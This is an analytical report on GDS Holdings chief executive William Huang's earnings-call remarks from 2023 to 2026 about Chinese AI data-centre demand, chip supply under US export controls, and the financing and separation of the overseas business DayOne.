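# William Huang of GDS on Chinese AI demand and chip supply

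## How GDS sells data-centre capacity and what Huang's remarks can show

William Huang (Huang Wei, 黄伟) is the founder, chairman and chief executive of GDS Holdings, a Shanghai company that builds and runs data centres for China's largest cloud, internet and AI firms. Its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, and it still owns a stake in DayOne, the business it built abroad. Huang takes questions from bank analysts every quarter, and people who track Chinese AI computing follow his answers because his customers order space well before they install chips in it.

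GDS supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and its customers bring and run the servers, including the AI chips. Bamboo Works, which writes about Chinese companies for investors, calls GDS China's leading independent data-centre operator. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GDS Holdings (GDS) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, nearly all of GDS's revenue comes from data-centre services and very little from selling equipment. Because GDS holds no stock of processors, Huang learns about chip supply indirectly, from when customers sign for a hall and how fast they fill it.

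Most new orders come from hyperscale customers, which are very large cloud, internet or AI companies that lease whole halls or buildings. On GDS's March 2026 call, Huang said the company had about 1,000 customers but that China's top three AI players were driving most of the new demand.

Those customers run two kinds of AI work. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Training can happen far from any city, where land and power are plentiful, while inference often needs to be near users to answer them quickly. GDS divides its sites along similar lines. Its established, or tier-one, markets are in and near the largest cities. Its new markets are more distant places with room for large clusters, such as Horinger and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, Zhongwei in Ningxia and Shaoguan in Guangdong. Huang said in March that the new markets would host mainly training,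 but also some inference.

The chips are either domestic, meaning that Chinese companies designed them, or imported, mostly from Nvidia. US export controls require a licence to ship the most powerful AI processors to China, and they also cover much of the machinery for making such chips. The US government has changed the rules several times since October 2022, so a Chinese buyer cannot be sure that an order for Nvidia chips will arrive. In March 2026 Huang said he felt more certain about supply, partly because of changes in US export policy and better domestic chips. In November, however, Zhang (2026) wrote in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, published in the state-run Global Times, that tighter US controls were speeding up China's drive to make its own chips.

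### From land to a paying customer

A project starts with what GDS calls powered land, which is development land where it has secured, or expects to secure, electricity. According to GDS's transcript of its May 2026 call, Huang said the company typically buys land from the government first and receives a power quota once customers have committed. In August he said approvals move from the municipal government to the provincial and then the central office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. GDS's figures for powered land can therefore include electricity it has not yet secured.

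The customer then signs a sales agreement. The part that binds the customer is the booking: a fixed amount of capacity on take-or-pay terms, which oblige the customer to pay for it whether or not it uses it. Newman told analysts in March that these contracts run for seven to ten years, mostly ten. (Daniel Newman is GDS's chief financial officer and handles most questions about money and timing.)

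The same document usually contains a reservation, in which GDS agrees to hold further capacity for the customer, typically at the same site, though the customer has not yet committed to pay for it. Huang said on GDS's August 2026 call that customers had exercised 100% of their reservations over the previous 12 to 18 months. That record is good but short, and demand was rising for most of the period.

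A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a statement of intent that comes before a binding order. GDS reported MOUs in March and reservations in August. When Edison Lee of Jefferies asked whether a reservation was a sort of MOU, Newman answered "Not exactly", so the two figures should not go into one series.

GDS then has to build the space by the delivery date in the agreement, which is up to four quarters after the booking. Newman said in March that building takes about four quarters because many of the new orders are for sites where GDS had nothing before. GDS borrows around 60% of a project's cost and funds the rest itself.

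After GDS delivers the space, the customer moves in, installing equipment and starting to pay in stages. How long this takes varies by contract. In its forecasts, GDS assumes that customers fill the space at an even rate over four quarters on average, which Newman said was faster than in the older cloud business. The backlog, which is capacity that customers have booked but GDS does not yet bill for, was 757 MW in mid-2026.

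GDS's floor-space figures show how much space customers have contracted for but are not yet paying for. According to GDS's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), the company had 684,977 square metres in service at the end of June. Customers had committed to 92.4% of that area and were using 79.2%. The difference is roughly 90,000 square metres of finished space that customers had signed for but not yet moved into. Customers had also committed to about 152,000 square metres that were still under construction.

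### A 100 MW order

The August figures can be used to follow a 100 MW order from start to finish. New capacity costs about RMB 20 million per megawatt to build, so the order would require an investment of about RMB 2 billion, of which GDS would borrow about RMB 1.2 billion. Newman estimated that the backlog would earn an average of RMB 2.2 million per megawatt a year in adjusted EBITDA, GDS's measure of operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. The table assumes that delivery takes the full four quarters and that profit rises in proportion to the space in use. Real profit would probably lag a little, since a half-empty hall still needs staff and maintenance.

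| Quarters after booking | Capacity in use | Adjusted EBITDA, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (construction) | 0 MW | none |
| 5 | 25 MW | RMB 55 million |
| 6 | 50 MW | RMB 110 million |
| 7 | 75 MW | RMB 165 million |
| 8 | 100 MW | RMB 220 million |

The full hall yields RMB 220 million a year, or 11% of what it cost. That is the top of the 10% to 11% range that Newman gives for new investments. At that rate, a hall needs about nine years of full use to earn back its cost, before interest, and the contract lasts ten at most. GDS plans to sell its data centres to other investors before the nine years are up, after filling them and holding them for a qualifying period.

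Until then, GDS and its suppliers have to carry the cost. According to *GDS Q3 2026*, a newsletter piece on the November results (Sean, 2026), GDS expected to carry out about RMB 12 billion of construction in 2026 but pay only about RMB 8.5 billion of it that year and pay suppliers the rest later.

Suppose the customer has signed and GDS has built the hall on time, but the chips are late and the racks are empty. If the contract lets the customer delay its whole move-in by two quarters, GDS earns about RMB 110 million less adjusted EBITDA over the period than planned, and still owes interest on its RMB 1.2 billion. The delay does not change the booking recorded when the customer signed.

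Yang Liu of Morgan Stanley asked management in August whether take-or-pay prevents this. Huang replied with a favourable view of chip supply, and Liu had to ask again. Newman then said that the delivery date was fixed, that the move-in period varied, and that GDS had tried to choose contracts with a short move-in and a fixed commitment. He added that actual move-in could be faster or slower than forecast, though he did not expect a material difference. He did not say what a customer owes for an empty hall in the months after delivery. His answer suggests that take-or-pay protects GDS well over the life of a contract but less during the first year, when a chip shortage would hurt the company.

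This makes move-in a better guide to chip supply than bookings, but still a rough one. GDS counts space as in use when it begins to earn revenue, so a customer paying on schedule for empty racks is counted the same way as one whose racks are full of processors. Move-in also depends on the timing of old orders. In 2026 customers were mostly filling capacity they had booked in 2025 or earlier, and Newman warned against reading anything into a single quarter. Much of the space also holds no AI chips. When Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs asked in August how the year's move-in divided between GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and the CPUs of ordinary cloud servers, Huang had no detailed number and guessed "around 50-50".

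### Huang as a witness

Huang speaks to people who own GDS shares or might buy them, and he wants them to believe in its growth. He had particular reason to want this in 2026, because the shares had lost nearly 60% over the year by late November, according to METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026). His forecasts come with the usual legal notice that results may differ. The counts of space that customers have committed to and are using deserve more trust, because GDS publishes them every quarter on the same definitions, although they are unaudited. GDS has no such series to support a remark that supply is "catching up".

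On these calls, Huang also does not name his largest customers or say whose chips they install. He may not know everything about how the halls are used. In May he said that GDS already served GPU-rental firms "indirectly", so the company on the contract may not be the one using the processors. When asked in August to divide demand between training and inference, he said only that the new markets would host both. GDS also serves only part of the Chinese market. In March Newman put the whole market at around 3 gigawatts a year, when GDS's sales target was 500 MW.

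Huang answers in English, quickly and in fragments, and transcription software handles his speech poorly. The best texts to quote are the transcripts GDS posts on its investor site, which include the one for the May 2026 call and LSEG's *Q3 2024 GDS Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). They are not perfect. In the May transcript, Newman subtracts RMB 24 billion of debt from a RMB 40 billion budget and gets RMB 14 billion instead of RMB 16 billion.

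GDS also published its own transcript of the March 2026 call, which Reuters summarised the next day in *GDS Holdings Limited Publishes Transcript for Q4 2025 Earnings Conference Call*. The machine-made transcripts in circulation match that summary on the main figures but differ from each other in important places. One has Huang recalling that GDS used to say "wait and see" about chips, while another has "we're in the sea". They also give different names for the investor that bought $300 million of GDS's preferred shares.

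One of the transcripts also names the wrong speaker. When Yang Liu asked how likely the MOUs were to become contracts, the reply was that conversion was highly certain and would probably come within two quarters. The transcript attributes this to Newman, then changes the name to Huang partway through a later sentence about how local governments choose whom to sell land to. Another version attributes the whole reply to the speaker who answers as Huang in the rest of the session. The reply also counts off points with "this is number one", as Huang habitually does. The optimism about MOUs almost certainly came from Huang, the chief executive, and should not count as a second opinion from Newman, the finance chief.

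The August call survives mainly as a rough machine transcript, which renders "inference" as "influence" and provincial approval as approval at the "prevention level". Its version of the prepared remarks matches two other sources. A Chinese market report, *AI Boom Fuels GDS-SW's Rapid Expansion*, gives the same figures for bookings, reservations and backlog, and Benzinga's *GDS CEO Says AI Is Transforming The Business* quotes the opening lines in the same words. The transcript is less reliable for the unscripted answers. When Huang replied to Liu about late GPUs, he began to explain what was behind a large share of the new orders, but the transcript breaks off where he would have named it.

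## Why GDS built a business abroad and separated it as DayOne

William Huang chairs both GDS and DayOne, according to The Standard's *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over US1 billion sources say*. He said very little about DayOne on GDS's calls in the first half of 2026. In his opening remarks on the March call, he mentioned it once, as a source of cash. On the May call (GDS Holdings, 2026), he did not mention it and left the subject to Newman.

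Huang didn't explain, in those opening remarks or on the May call, why he went abroad or gave up control of the business. Both calls came years after GDS first bought land overseas, so his silence is weak evidence of what he had in mind at the time. The dates, the customers and the money are better evidence, though they can't show which motive mattered most to him.

### Building around Singapore

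GDS began expanding overseas in 2021, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a Chinese press account of DayOne's prospectus. That year it acquired land in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and on Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. In May 2022 it registered a Singapore-based holding company for all its data centres outside mainland China. This company became GDS International and later DayOne.

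The same account, citing The Information, links the timing to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. GDS won an order from ByteDance in 2020 and moved into Southeast Asia the following year, as TikTok was growing quickly there. In 2022, spending on TikTok's shopping service in the region more than quadrupled. It is plausible that GDS was following a Chinese customer abroad, but this is the reporters' explanation, and they don't attribute it to Huang.

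Singapore has excellent network connections but little room for large data centres. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019, largely because of the electricity they use, and later reopened applications through a small pilot scheme. GDS won a place in the pilot in 2023, but the resulting project, which started in 2025, is only about 20 MW. By September 2026, ByteDance alone had committed to 838 MW at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland.

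DayOne treats Singapore, Johor and the Riau Islands, which include Batam, as a single market. Singapore supplies the connections, Johor has cheaper land and power, and Batam has space to expand. In its prospectus, DayOne puts its share of bookings in the three places at about 33%. Mingtiandi reports that GDS formed a joint venture with Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund in 2023 to build data centres across the country, including a 72 MW campus on Batam, and that the fund later bought into DayOne.

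DayOne sells much the same thing as GDS, also on take-or-pay terms, but its contracts run longer, usually 10 to 15 years, and it builds faster. 智东西 gives a construction time of 8.5 to 12 months, with much of the building arriving as prefabricated modules. By September 2026 DayOne had 962 MW in service and 1,328 MW under construction, which together nearly equal the 2.3 GW that customers had booked. DayOne had grown to about the size of GDS, which had total bookings of 1.8 GW in the spring.

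DayOne's revenue still depends on very few customers. The largest provided 69.4% of revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in 郑's *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (2026). The prospectus describes this customer only as a technology company with a leading short-video platform, but The Information and 信報's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃* (2026) both identified it as ByteDance. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, was second, with about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

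For now, DayOne's international business consists mainly of serving one Chinese company, ByteDance, outside China. Future revenue should be less concentrated, because ByteDance's 838 MW is a little over a third of what DayOne has booked.

### How GDS gave up control

GDS let outside investors pay for most of this growth, and its own share shrank with each round.

| Date | Transaction | GDS's stake afterwards |
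|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Series A, roughly $0.7 billion | 52.7% |
| December 2024 | Series B, $1.2 billion | 35.6% |
| Early 2026 | GDS sells $385 million of shares back to DayOne | valued at $2.2 billion |
| June 2026 | Series C closes at $4.5 billion | about 19.4% |

The Series A figure is the $1.9 billion that 智东西 gives for Series A and B combined, minus the Series B round. The Series C round raised $1.3 billion in 2025 and $3.2 billion in 2026. Existing investors led its final close, according to *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026). Two of them, the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse, now each own about 19.5% of DayOne, slightly more than GDS does.

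GDS lost control of GDS International, its business abroad, in the Series B round. It no longer had a majority of the shares or the right to appoint a majority of the board, so it stopped including the business's revenue and borrowing in its consolidated accounts and treated it as an investment. GDS International took the name DayOne on 1 January 2025.

GDS would have needed about $3 billion to keep its controlling 52.7% stake through the Series B and C rounds, which raised $5.7 billion. In March 2026 it had $2.8 billion in cash, and that was after selling some of its DayOne shares. It was also heavily in debt when it gave up control, with net debt at 6.8 times annualised adjusted EBITDA at the end of 2024.

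DayOne's spending has kept growing since. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.11 billion on land, buildings and equipment, about six times its revenue for the period. That is around RMB 21 billion, roughly twice what GDS planned to invest in China in the whole year. DayOne's operations brought in only $14 million of cash over the same six months. By the end of June it had borrowed $4.4 billion, none of which appears as debt on GDS's balance sheet.

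DayOne's foreign investors and customers may also have preferred a company with some distance from China. DayOne says its governance, operations, finance and technology are separate from GDS's, and Mingtiandi reports that analysts saw the new name as a way to distance it from GDS. DayOne's own explanation, reproduced by Caproasia, is that the name expresses an entrepreneurial spirit and a focus on customers. The separation is real in ownership and accounting, but hard to call complete while Huang chairs both companies.

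Some commercial ties between GDS and DayOne outlasted the change of name. DayOne attributes part of its recent losses to the cost of ending an arrangement for GDS to provide it with customer support. This suggests that GDS's customer relationships still had some value to DayOne after the split, though it is unclear from the account which customers the arrangement covered.

### What GDS did with the money

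GDS announced the $385 million sale on 13 January 2026. BriefGlance's *GDS Nets $385M in DayOne Sale, Fueling China Data Center Push* (2026) reports that GDS got back about 95% of the money it had put into DayOne by selling shares for 6.5 times what it had paid for them. These figures imply that GDS had invested about $405 million in all, and that the shares it sold had cost about $59 million and made up about 15% of its holding.

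In March Newman valued GDS's remaining stake in DayOne at $2.2 billion, based on the price investors paid in the Series C round. That was $11 for each of GDS's US-listed shares, up from $6.75 after the Series B round, even though GDS had sold part of the stake in between. GDS's shares closed at $34.77 after its August results, so at the March valuation the stake was worth almost a third of the share price.

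Huang mentioned DayOne only once in his March remarks, when explaining how GDS would use this money. He said GDS was building up its land, power and funding to meet demand for AI data centres in China, and listed the DayOne sale among its sources of cash. Newman said the $2.8 billion put GDS in an ideal position "as we prepare for a new growth phase", and in May he described the sale as "capital recycling". GDS had used money from foreign investors interested in Southeast Asian data centres to help pay for its expansion in China.

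The stake also appears to have raised GDS's reported profit. *GDS does data centers* (Yu, 2026) reports that GDS earned RMB 838 million in the second quarter of 2026, including a gain of RMB 960 million from the dilution of an outside investment. When a company sells new shares at a high price, an existing shareholder owns a smaller part of a more valuable business, and its accounts can show the difference as a gain. Yu does not name the investment, but it is very likely DayOne, which closed its Series C round that quarter. Without this non-cash gain, GDS would have made a loss.

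The evidence strongly suggests that GDS separated DayOne to raise capital and realise value. Huang and Newman's statements in 2026 directly support this explanation for the share sale. For the loss of control in 2024, the explanation is based on the sums involved.

### Chips that China could not import

Access to Nvidia chips may be another reason for a Chinese data-centre company to build in Malaysia. A Chinese company that cannot import the chips could rent them in a third country and use them remotely. A data centre in Johor might therefore sell Chinese customers access to chips that GDS could not offer in Shanghai.

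This can't have been the original purpose, because GDS bought its land in Johor and Batam in 2021 and registered the overseas company in May 2022, several months before the controls of October 2022. It could still explain some of the later growth. The capacity DayOne was billing customers for rose from 213 MW in mid-2025 to 666 MW a year later, while Chinese companies could not count on buying Nvidia chips for use at home.

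DayOne had at least one tenant in this trade. Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed, rented 18 MW from it in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that gives Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips and faces allegations of diverting such chips into China. But 18 MW is less than 2% of DayOne's capacity in service.

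ByteDance matters far more, and according to The Information it uses its DayOne capacity for video services and processing e-commerce transactions. TikTok would need servers near its foreign users for this even if Nvidia could sell freely in China. The same halls could also hold chips for training or running models, and the reported figures do not separate the two kinds of work. DayOne is preparing for large amounts of Nvidia equipment. It is working with the Australian company Firmus on a 360 MW AI campus in Batam designed around one of Nvidia's platforms, although the reports do not name the campus's customers.

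Huang did not cite access to foreign chips as a reason for building or separating DayOne in his March opening remarks or on the May call. When Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs asked him about imported chips in May, he answered only for GDS's customers in China, whose forecast move-in did not depend on those chips. His silence does not rule out the motive, since the chairman of a company seeking a US listing would have little to gain from publicizing a way around US controls. But access to chips explains at most part of the demand for DayOne's space, and the need for capital better explains why GDS separated the company.

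### The stalled listing and the November 2026 rule

DayOne's plans for an initial public offering (IPO) grew with its valuation. Bloomberg's *GDS-Backed DayOne Is Said to Seek $1 Billion in Funding Round* (2025) reported that in early 2025 the company was considering a US IPO of about $500 million, but then put a private funding round first. By February 2026 it was aiming to raise about $5 billion in the IPO at a valuation of up to $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Asian Firm DayOne Said to Pick Banks for $5 Billion US IPO* (2026). DayOne (2026) announced its public filing on 5 October. At a $20 billion valuation, GDS's 19.4% stake would be worth nearly $3.9 billion before dilution from any new shares.

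Later in October DayOne was considering a smaller offering of $2.5 billion to $3 billion. On 20 November 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划* reported that DayOne had paused the IPO because investors doubted that the high valuations of data-centre companies would last. The IPO might still go ahead in 2027. If DayOne has not listed by the end of 2030, a qualifying majority of its preferred shareholders can require it to begin a formal process for letting them exit.

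A new US rule took effect on 19 November, the day before that report. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The US government then put Megaspeed and its units, including Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist. On 24 November DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix and would finish within 90 days. The US government has given data-centre operators in Malaysia and some other countries the same length of time to obtain a licence if they want to keep buying advanced American hardware.

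Losing 18 MW will not hurt DayOne much. The greater risk is that ByteDance and other Chinese customers can't get licences for the chips they meant to install in space they have booked. Even with take-or-pay contracts, they might delay moving in or book less in future. ByteDance provided about $354 million of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. The share at risk depends on how much of ByteDance's work at DayOne needs advanced chips, which neither company has disclosed.

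Separating from GDS gives DayOne little protection here, because the rule depends on who uses the computing power, and DayOne's largest user is Chinese. Building in Finland instead of Malaysia would not change that.

DayOne may feel the effects first through its lenders, since it earns far too little to pay for its own construction. In October 2026 it arranged RM15 billion of debt, roughly $3.7 billion. Banks have already reacted quickly in the case of another operator in Malaysia, Bridge Data Centres. After it removed Megaspeed from its halls in February, its US banks tightened their loan documents to limit their legal risk. People familiar with DayOne's plans told reporters that it would have to cut every link to Megaspeed before investors would consider the IPO again.

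DayOne did not respond to a request for comment on Speedmatrix, and ChinaTechNews does not quote William Huang on the rule. The rule may affect his two companies differently. If Chinese companies lose access to Nvidia chips abroad, they may move some of their computing back to China and run it on domestic chips in data centers like those of GDS.

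## Waiting for chips, from 2023 to November 2025

GDS got little business from the first wave of AI building in China, in 2023 and 2024. Cloud and internet companies mainly wanted remote sites for training, while GDS's Chinese sites were all in its established markets. Huang told investors that inference would bring AI customers to those markets next. The first big order came in early 2025, but by then he was worried about whether customers could get chips, and for much of the year he described GDS's position as "wait and see". On 19 November 2025 he said GDS would pursue new business more aggressively.

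### Before DeepSeek

AI came up on GDS's calls soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A machine-generated summary of its 15 March 2023 call lists growing AI-driven demand among the trends helping the industry. GDS reported 74,000 square metres, or 178 MW, of new bookings for 2022. That figure probably includes a 64 MW project in Johor, Malaysia, because GDS later put its Chinese bookings for the year at about 50,000 square metres.

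In October 2023 the US government extended its export controls to the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China after the first round of rules. On its annual results call on 26 March 2024, GDS said there was AI demand but that China's supply of GPUs was limiting it. Management expected a stronger recovery in late 2024 or 2025. Bookings in China for 2023 were again about 50,000 square metres. The summaries of these two calls do not separate Huang's remarks from Newman's.

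In a call on 19 November 2024 that LSEG transcribed, Huang said the first wave of AI demand was for training and the second would be for inference, which customers had to do in the established markets. He said AI orders there were still "quite small", and most customers wanted space they could move into at once. But customers had moved into more than 25,000 square metres of GDS's space in the third quarter, a record, and Huang gave AI as the main reason.

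Huang was already turning down some kinds of business, and GDS (2024) said in its results that day that it was "being selective on new orders". Yang Liu of Morgan Stanley asked whether GDS would invest more aggressively in China once it had a real-estate investment trust (REIT), a listed fund that would buy its finished data centres. Huang replied that his first priority was to stabilise the Chinese business and fill the space GDS already had. He said he would take more new orders once GDS could "recycle capital" by selling data centres to the REIT.

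GDS's Chinese business then had net debt of 7.4 times its annualised adjusted EBITDA. Debt was therefore the original reason for choosing orders carefully, at least four months before Huang connected the policy with chips.

### DeepSeek and the 152 MW order

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that came close to the best American ones and cost far less to run. On the call of 19 March, GDS reported bookings of 49,000 square metres for 2024, about the same as in each of the previous two years, but Huang's tone had changed. "The race is on for AI in China," he said, adding that demand for inference in the established markets could reach several gigawatts over the next few years.

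Sara Wang of UBS asked what orders to expect during the rest of 2025, and whether AI was filling the empty space. Huang replied, "We love DeepSeek," and said it had brought inference to China earlier than everyone expected. He also argued that inference has to be close to existing cloud sites and that GDS had land in the right places. When Jonathan Atkin of RBC asked about AI start-ups, Huang said established companies accounted for most of the demand.

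Huang had an obvious interest in this view, since GDS had no remote sites to sell. But VNET (2025), a competing Chinese data-centre company, also reported that advances in open models had brought it new orders in the first quarter.

GDS had just won its largest order ever in China, for 152 MW, or around 40,000 square metres. It came from an existing hyperscale customer and covered two sites, one near Beijing and the other near Shanghai. GDS had to deliver within six months, and the customer committed to filling the space within another six. In the previous few years, customers had typically filled their space two years or more after ordering it.

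The work would cost an extra RMB 2.3 billion in 2025, or about RMB 15 million per megawatt. That is well below the RMB 20 million per megawatt that GDS gave in 2026 as the cost of new capacity, because GDS had already paid for part of the work at both sites. Huang said the order carried no chip supply risk. He did not say why, but the customer had probably secured its chips before signing.

On the same call he introduced the "wait and see" policy. He was willing to commit to orders that customers would fill over the next few quarters, where he saw no significant risk, but he wanted to know more about chip supply before committing to later ones. He told Wang that he could see a large pipeline of possible orders and that GDS was ready to take any of them "if we wish".

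Huang also thought GDS would lose little by waiting. He expected supply and demand in the established markets to balance within six to twelve months, and he hoped prices would improve. Many competitors had only small, scattered sites, which did not suit AI customers. After the 152 MW order, GDS would still have land for around 900 MW, and it could start building when the terms were right.

### The H20 and a quiet summer

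In April 2025, about a month after that call, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits.

On the call of 20 May, Yang Liu asked whether any orders were still coming in. Huang said demand was generally very strong but it was too early to give a target. He admitted to short-term uncertainty about chips and said training would suffer. But he argued that GDS's customers mostly wanted space for inference, which relies less on GPUs and also uses ordinary processors. He was confident that GDS could sell all 900 MW within four years.

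After Newman's next answer, Huang added that customers had been testing Chinese GPUs for some time, and that these would catch up in the next twelve months if imports ran into trouble. This was an early form of his November argument, but he gave no figures for performance or output.

The bookings GDS (2025) reported that day looked strong. Edison Lee of Jefferies put them at 46,000 square metres for the first quarter, almost as much as in the whole of 2024. Lee also mentioned industry talk that the Chinese government wanted to approve every AI data centre of 7 MW or more and preferred state-owned companies to build them. Huang thought the policy was aimed mainly at state companies' investments. He said GDS already had power quotas for most of the 900 MW, so new rules would not affect it.

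In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government would let it sell the H20 in China again. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip.

On 20 August GDS (2025) reported second-quarter bookings of 23,000 square metres, mainly from traditional internet and cloud business. Huang said AI demand had been "relatively quiet" because customers were uncertain about chip supply. He thought they would need some time to weigh performance, technology and availability before choosing between imported and domestic chips. "We are still in a period of wait and see," he said, and expected a clearer view after a few more months.

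This undercut what he had said in May. If inference needed GPUs so much less than training did, a shortage should not have weakened AI demand in the markets where GDS sold space for inference.

In March "wait and see" had meant that GDS was choosing whether to take orders, but in August it meant that GDS was waiting for customers to decide which chips to buy. While it waited, GDS did early work on some of its sites so that it could build quickly. It had also raised $676 million from bonds and shares in the second quarter, partly to repay debt. Huang believed GDS would probably develop all 900 MW and more, and that the only question was when demand would take off.

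When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked in August what was still holding up AI orders, Newman said bookings would be much stronger without the chip problem. He said he thought customers were now waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. "It may not just be all about H20, H20, H20," he said. Huang did not mention the H20 by name that month. Permission to sell the H20 had done little for supply by then. Fortune (2025) reported a week later that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in its latest quarter and had left possible H20 sales in China out of its next forecast.

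### The call of 19 November 2025

Huang sounded much more confident three months later. GDS (2025) reported new bookings of 75,000 square metres, or 240 MW, for the first nine months and expected nearly 300 MW for the year. About 65% of the 2025 bookings were related to AI. He said the industry's downturn was over and that customers were planning to invest hundreds of billions.

Yang Liu asked what would have to happen for the Chinese market to turn. Huang pointed to his customers' five-year investment plans and to domestic chips, which he said were "catching up" in efficiency and production capacity. "That means the real data center opportunity is coming," he said. In his opening remarks, he had based his confidence in future AI demand on the development of Chinese technology.

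In October 2025 the Communist Party published proposals for China's next five-year plan, which call for greater self-reliance in technology. Huang did not cite them in his opening remarks, but GMT8 Press' *GDS Holdings Ltd. Sponsored ADR Class A (GDS.US)* (2025) made the connection in its account of the results.

Michael Elias of TD Cowen asked whether training sites in China would reach the gigawatt scale of those in the United States. Huang answered that every big customer was now talking about gigawatt-sized new demand, and compared the situation to the American market three years earlier. GMT8 Press gives the size as "multi-megawatt", evidently a translation error. The customers were discussing future needs, and GDS had not booked anything close to a gigawatt.

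Huang now said that 900 MW of powered land would not be enough. It would last three years at the 2025 rate of about 300 MW a year, but a single customer with gigawatt plans could use all of it. He thought the 900 MW was particularly suitable for inference. He expected Chinese technology companies to continue "massive training", and for that GDS would buy land where power was very cheap, though as near to the big cities as it could. In May he had told investors that training was not GDS's target.

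Sara Wang and Daley Li of Bank of America asked about government limits on new power quotas, which Li had heard were tightened in the second quarter. Huang agreed that it was very difficult to get new quotas around the largest cities, but said GDS had prepared for this and already had its 900 MW there. He had not heard of such limits in remote areas, where the problem was finding someone to buy the power.

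Huang was less forthcoming about imported chips. Frank Louthan of Raymond James asked about DayOne's funding and when GDS's customers would be able to get GPUs and install more of them. Huang answered only the part about DayOne. Louthan repeated the question about installations, but Newman took it to be about DayOne, and Huang talked about DayOne again. This may have been a misunderstanding, but investors got no answer about the main risk Huang had been warning of since March.

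### What held bookings back

GDS's 2025 bookings came to over 300 MW, about three times the level of each of the previous three years. If the fourth quarter's orders used as much power per square metre as the earlier ones, booked floor space only slightly less than doubled from 2024, to about 94,000 square metres. AI halls use more power in the same space. The 152 MW order came to 3.8 kW per square metre, compared with 2.4 kW for the bookings GDS reported for 2022.

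In GDS's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Newman later described the year as a very strong first quarter followed by three at a lower, consistent level. The floor-space figures are less regular than that. The table's third-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the first two quarters.

| Quarter of 2025 | New bookings (sq m) | Without the 152 MW order (sq m) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46,000 | about 6,000 |
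| Second | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Third | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |

The first quarter was strong because of one order. Without it, GDS would have booked less than in the second quarter, when the H20 was restricted. Judging by the year's total, GDS booked at least 60 MW in the fourth quarter. Part of the unevenness between quarters came from the timing of a single customer and would have occurred even with plenty of chips.

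The AI share of bookings is better evidence of a chip shortage. If Huang's 65% referred to the 240 MW booked by September, AI bookings came to 156 MW, almost exactly the size of the one large order, and GDS booked almost no other AI business in those nine months. If he meant the nearly 300 MW expected for the year, other AI orders would total about 40 MW, some of them from the fourth quarter. In either case, most of GDS's AI bookings for 2025 came from a customer that Huang said had no problem with chips. The other large customers, whose spending plans he repeatedly cited, had ordered very little AI space from GDS.

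GDS's competitor VNET also had a slow second quarter. VNET (2025) reported 4 MW of new retail orders for those three months and a 20 MW wholesale order from a cloud customer. One competitor's quarter is limited evidence, but it suggests that the lull was not entirely GDS's doing.

Huang's caution probably mattered most early in the year. In March he could see orders he was choosing not to pursue, and before the 152 MW order GDS had planned to invest only RMB 2.5 billion in 2025, down from RMB 3 billion in 2024. But neither he nor Newman named an order that GDS had refused because of chips, and by August Newman was saying all GDS could do was get prepared. A company turning away large AI orders is unlikely to have said that. Uncertainty about chips is the best explanation for the missing AI orders in the middle of the year. It covers both customers who could not get chips and those who were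 waiting for better ones.

The change in the outlook for chips does not fully explain why Huang became more aggressive in November. He had hoped for better prices, but he said that prices for new data centres had not changed in two years. GDS's finances had improved, however. Its REIT had been trading in Shanghai since 8 August and was 45.8% above its offer price, and net debt had fallen to 6.0 times annualised adjusted EBITDA. Huang had said a year earlier that GDS would take more orders once it could recycle capital. It now could, so it would have had good reason to expand even if the outlook for chips had stayed the same.

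## Domestic chips and gigawatt orders in 2026

On GDS's call of 17 March 2026, Huang said AI in China had "really taken off" and called the growing supply of high-performance domestic chips "a key enabler". GDS had already booked 200 MW that year, about two-thirds of its 2025 total, and had MOUs for more than 500 MW in addition. Most of this came from its three largest customers. Huang targeted over 500 MW of new bookings for 2026.

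Sara Wang of UBS reminded Huang of his caution in 2025 and asked whether chip supply had really improved. Huang said supply was more certain because of changes in US export policy and progress by Chinese chipmakers. He defended the earlier wait as discipline about capital spending. Later in the call, he told Ellie Jiang of Macquarie that demand already existed in 2025 and that chip supply had been the only problem. His explanation omitted GDS's debt, which had also held the company back.

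When he mentioned US policy, he probably meant the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. But a US licence does not guarantee delivery, because the Chinese government also influences which foreign chips its companies buy.

### A forecast without imported chips

On the GDS Holdings call in May, Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the year's expected move-in relied on imported chips. Huang said the forecast was "all based on the domestic chip supply chain", and that there might be some upside if imports came.

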